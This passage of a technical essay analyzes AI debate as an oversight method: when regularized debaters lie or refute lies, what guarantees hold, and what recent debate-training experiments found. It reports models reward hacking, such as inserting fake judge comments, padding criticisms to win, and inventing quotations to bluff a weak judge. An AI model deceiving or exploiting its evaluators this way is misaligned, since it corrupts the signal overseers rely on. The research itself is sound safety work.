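| 1 time in 10,000 | 88% | 0.01% |
| 1 time in 100,000 | 42% | 1.6% |
| 1 time in 1,000,000 | 7% | 46% |

Without a penalty, the Nash equilibrium has Bob always refuting the lie and Alice never lying, whatever the starting models. In the regularized game, Alice's honesty depends on how readily Bob's starting model finds the refutation. The judge and Alice's starting model are the same in every row. A heavier penalty has a similar effect. At τ = 0.2, a Bob whose starting model refutes the lie 0.1% of the time refutes it 5% of the time after training, and Alice lies 20% of the time.

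The equilibrium also predicts that debaters will catch lies that decide the verdict but miss many that barely affect it. If a refutation adds d to Bob's chance of winning, he uses it more than half the time only if his starting model used it with probability at least about exp(−d/τ). That threshold is about 1 in 73,000 for a refutation that adds 0.8, and about 1 in 17 for one that adds 0.2.

The regularized game also makes a definite prediction even when the original game has many Nash equilibria. In *DICE*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use this property in systems where several language models cooperate on a task and can switch back and forth between equally workable ways of dividing the labor. They train toward an entropy-regularized QRE with a separate temperature for each agent and situation, and report an average gain of 8.5 percentage points over other fine-tuning methods on reasoning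 and planning benchmarks. Their proof of uniqueness requires the regularization to outweigh the agents' influence on one another. They treat this condition mainly as a design principle, because it can be too conservative for language models. In a zero-sum debate with simultaneous arguments, the regularized equilibrium is unique without this condition.

### Guarantees for exact play

Most theory about debate concerns optimal debaters. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, call a debate ε-truth promoting if every Nash equilibrium leads to an answer within ε of the truth. The ε allows for error in the answer but not in the debaters' strategies, so the definition does not apply to a regularized equilibrium.

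In their model, the world is a list of features, and each debater reveals one feature per round for N rounds. They prove that the debate promotes the truth if the answer depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal them all. The proof assumes a debater who makes no mistakes. If a debater picks a relevant new feature 95% of the time and the answer depends on 20 features, the debater has a 36% chance of revealing all 20 in 20 rounds, though the opponent may happen to reveal the missing ones.

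### Guarantees for approximate play

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that tolerates small errors in strategy. Its protocol addresses a trick called an obfuscated argument. Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but if finding a factor is infeasible, he can't say which of her claims about the ranges is false.

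In prover-estimator debate, Bob only has to estimate the probability that each of Alice's subclaims is true. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. She earns a reward if his estimates are inconsistent in the direction she named. In the last round, human judgment replaces his estimates. If neither debater can locate the flaw in Alice's argument, she can't reliably find an error in his probabilities, so she gains very little.

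The guarantee has three main conditions. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim correctly. Bob must have more computation than Alice. The argument must also be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability e of being wrong, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most s·e. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues write ρ for this stability parameter s, which is unrelated to a reference policy.) In their example, two-thirds of published studies find that a drug works, and the claim that most studies support it has s = 4. A mathematical proof, which fails if any one step fails, can be much less stable. An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem that the 2026 version corrects.

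The theorem concerns Stackelberg equilibria, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds to it. Each debater may fall short of the best payoff by up to α. If the debate has d levels of subclaims and α is less than ε/s^(d+1), Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. This also requires that her ability to answer the subclaims and the stability of her argument each fail on at most a fraction ε/s^(d+1) of questions.

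These tolerances are small. With s = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.01, which guarantees 95% accuracy, α must be below 1/25,600. If the starting model follows a near-optimal strategy one time in a thousand, the divergence bound guarantees an α this small only when τ is below 0.000006, less than 1/12,000 of the value in the experiment of Arnesen and colleagues. The bound covers the worst case, so a larger τ might still work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

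An honest Alice is guaranteed an expected payoff of only 1/s^(d+1), or 1/256 in this example, while a Bob who plays well can keep the expected payoff of an always-wrong Alice near zero. At τ = 1/14, a difference of 1/256 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.06. If the starting model is right 70% of the time, the trained one would be right 71% of the time. Multiplying all the rewards by 256 would help, because it is equivalent to dividing the KL coefficient by 256.

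If both players may randomize and neither can gain more than α by deviating, Alice's strategy guarantees her a payoff within 2α of the most she could secure by committing first, so the order of moves matters little when α is small. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat strategies as fixed functions and construct Bob's after fixing Alice's. Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per level, so training two equal-sized models side by side does not automatically satisfy the conditions.

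Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers could use Alice's average payoff to tell whether training has succeeded, since unsound arguments would keep it below a known threshold. This check works only if Bob plays close to his best. If his estimates are noisy, Alice can profit from his mistakes, and a high payoff no longer shows that her answers are right.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on wrong answers without assuming that the debaters play an equilibrium. A Proposer answers a series of questions, a Responder argues against each answer, and neither knows in advance how the judge decides. If the judge is reliable, the number of wrong answers is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets. The Proposer's regret is the number of debates it loses. The Responder's regret is the number of debates it loses in which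 the Proposer's answer or argument could have been refuted. For example, if the Proposer loses 3% of debates and the Responder misses an available refutation in another 5%, at most 8% of answers are wrong. The bound allows debaters whose noise never disappears to keep making mistakes at a constant rate.

The sum must include the Responder's regret, because the Proposer can win while being wrong. In one of Lechner and colleagues' examples, the Responder always supports the Proposer's answer. The Proposer loses at most 1.5 debates on average, however many they hold, yet on average at least a quarter of its answers are wrong. The Responder's strategy is optimal if it prepares only for the worst case, in which it loses every debate whatever it says.

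### Adding noise on purpose

Noise can also help players learn. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies repeated games with too many actions to list. The paper assumes a player can call an oracle, a procedure that finds the best reply to the opponent's past play. In general, an efficient method that uses exact best replies can have regret of order √N, where N is the number of actions. If the player adds random noise to the payoffs before finding the best reply, regret after T rounds is only of order √(T log N). The main algorithm uses Gumbel noise, so by the earlier derivation each noisy best reply is a logit response to past payoffs.

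Average regret per round is of order √(log N/T) after T rounds, so the logarithm makes the number of texts, N, manageable. With log N = 1,082, average regret is 0.1 after about 108,000 rounds if the constant is 1. The effect of this noise fades as payoffs accumulate, unlike that of a fixed KL penalty. The result depends on an oracle that finds the best possible argument, which no language model can do reliably.

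Chen and colleagues also added noise to real debates, although they prompted the models rather than training them. Two copies of GPT-3.5 debated 100 reading-comprehension questions for up to five rounds, and a third copy judged the debates without seeing the passages. After each round, the judge gave the debaters its probability for each answer. In one condition, the researchers added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the probabilities each debater saw. In another, the debaters sampled their arguments at a temperature of 0.8 instead of always choosing the most likely token. A third condition used both kinds of noise, and a control used neither.

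All three kinds of noise raised the share of correct verdicts, but only the combination had a significant effect (p = 0.045 in a one-tailed test). With the combination, the judge also declined to answer less often. This is weak evidence, because a correction for three comparisons would make the result insignificant. We can also infer little about τ from it, because the noise was normal rather than Gumbel, sampling temperature is a different quantity from τ, and the debaters did not learn from one debate to the next.

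### Errors that do not depend on the stakes

The regularized equilibrium describes errors made by a debater who could argue better but would gain too little to offset the penalty. Such errors become rarer as rewards rise. Errors caused by limited ability may not become rarer, since no reward helps Bob find a factor that he has no feasible way to compute.

With errors of this kind, a lower τ can make lying more common. If Bob can find the flaw in only 20% of Alice's lies in the earlier example, however much he would gain by finding it, a lie wins 74% of the time, more often than an honest answer. Alice then lies 16% of the time at τ = 1/14 and 86% at τ = 0.01. Lying would become unprofitable only if Bob refuted more than a quarter of her lies.

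An experiment at Google DeepMind provides evidence of errors that the penalty does not explain. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticizes her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's is the rest.

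Bob's reward stopped rising fairly early. To find out why, Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and trained Bob separately with the true answers. He learned reasonably well when they rewarded him for saying whether her solution was right, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. If Bob can recognize an error but makes little progress in persuading the judge, the training signal is limiting him, and a logit response with a fixed temperature does not describe that limit.

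It is also hard to tell whether training has reached an equilibrium. Kenton and colleagues matched versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different points in training against each other. After about 40% of training, later versions no longer consistently beat earlier ones, and play showed no clear cycles. We would expect these results near an equilibrium, but also if both debaters had stopped improving for some other reason, because the test compares each debater only with versions of itself.

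Shared weights cause a further problem. In the equivalence theorem, each player can change its strategy while the other's stays fixed. When one network plays both roles, an update that improves Bob's criticism can also change Alice's solutions, and Kenton and colleagues note that the roles may interfere with each other. The two roles may also share blind spots, in which case Bob would be least likely to refute the errors Alice is most likely to make, as in the last row of the table above.

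### A judge who can be fooled

A judge's errors differ from the debaters' noise. If the judge rewards a false argument, a debater that uses it is responding correctly to its incentives. Reducing τ makes the problem worse. Suppose a made-up criticism raises Bob's chance of winning by 0.3, and his starting model makes such criticisms 1% of the time. After training at τ = 0.2, he makes them 4% of the time. At τ = 1/14 the rate is 40%, and at τ = 0.01 it is nearly 100%.

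The penalty therefore has two opposite effects on honesty. It makes Bob less likely to find rare but valid refutations, but it keeps him from exploiting the judge. We can't tell from the equilibrium analysis alone which effect is larger, because that depends on whether truth or trickery gains more votes and on how often the starting model produces each.

The experiment by Kenton and colleagues produced both valid criticism and trickery. When Alice trained without an opponent, she learned to insert fake comments from the judge, and was doing so in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. Her reward rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob as a critic, the judge remained about as reliable as before, and Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. More importantly, her accuracy stayed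 near its peak as training continued.

But this worked only when Bob's criticisms had a word limit. In early trials without one, his criticisms grew longer and he won on almost all problems, because the judge favored long criticisms. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but also left him less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

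When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, Bob often bluffed by inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply to him restored her accuracy to nearly its level with the stronger judge. A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues describe, had a less favorable result. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms.

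Another of their findings suggests that τ was very low, or that there was no penalty at all. They told some versions of Bob to confirm correct solutions and others to give the strongest evidence against any solution, but after training both behaved in the same adversarial way. In a regularized game, different instructions would amount to different reference policies, and the difference would persist in the odds after training. It would be too small to notice only if the penalty were very small compared with the rewards.

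Judge errors can also mislead the debaters about the truth. In the model of Lechner and colleagues, suppose the best deterministic learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge. If the judge errs in k rounds, some problems force every learner to make on the order of k·d mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each question, the number of mistakes grows as k plus smaller terms, so the error rate falls to the rate of bad feedback. Debaters see only the judge's verdict on the arguments they made, and their error rate can stay several times as high as the judge's.

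These results apply to debaters who cooperate to learn what the judge considers true. Lechner and colleagues also show that opposition can keep debaters from learning the right answers, even when they compete well. In one example, two debaters who each minimize their own worst-case regret can give wrong answers in half of all rounds, while two who cooperate make at most one mistake.

### Training at a single temperature

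Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater an answer to defend, so their debates measure something slightly different from a debater's honesty. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also assigns answers, and its prompt forbids debaters to concede. A debater assigned the wrong answer can still choose between honest and misleading arguments, but only the judge's accuracy shows whether the correct answer wins.

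In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The debaters also quoted nearly twice as many words from the story. Models trained to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no similar gain in accuracy and quoted less.

The improvement seems to come more from the judge seeing evidence for both sides than from refutation, although refutation keeps Alice honest in the example above. The judge was right in 77% of debates and in 75% of comparisons between two speakers who never saw each other's arguments. The judge was also as accurate when debaters gave one speech each, with no chance to reply, as when they gave two.

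Arnesen and colleagues chose their reward scale γ after a brief search and report accuracy for only one ratio of β to γ. Kenton and colleagues varied the word limit, the judge's strength and the number of speeches, but not a KL coefficient. Neither experiment therefore shows how honesty or judge accuracy changes with τ.

Arnesen and colleagues made one comparison that bears on whether a lower τ makes debaters win more often. They also trained a model on labels that recorded only which speech the judge preferred. As they note, this is equivalent to making γ infinite, which would reduce τ to zero. If training had fully succeeded, this model should have been the hardest to beat, because it would always have chosen its best arguments. Instead, it lost to all three models trained on the size of the judge's preference. The labels recorded even a tiny difference in confidence as a complete victory,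 and they estimated each speech's value from only one or two finished debates, so many of the labels probably reflected chance. In this experiment, the quality of the training data mattered more than the equilibrium the objective would have reached in theory.
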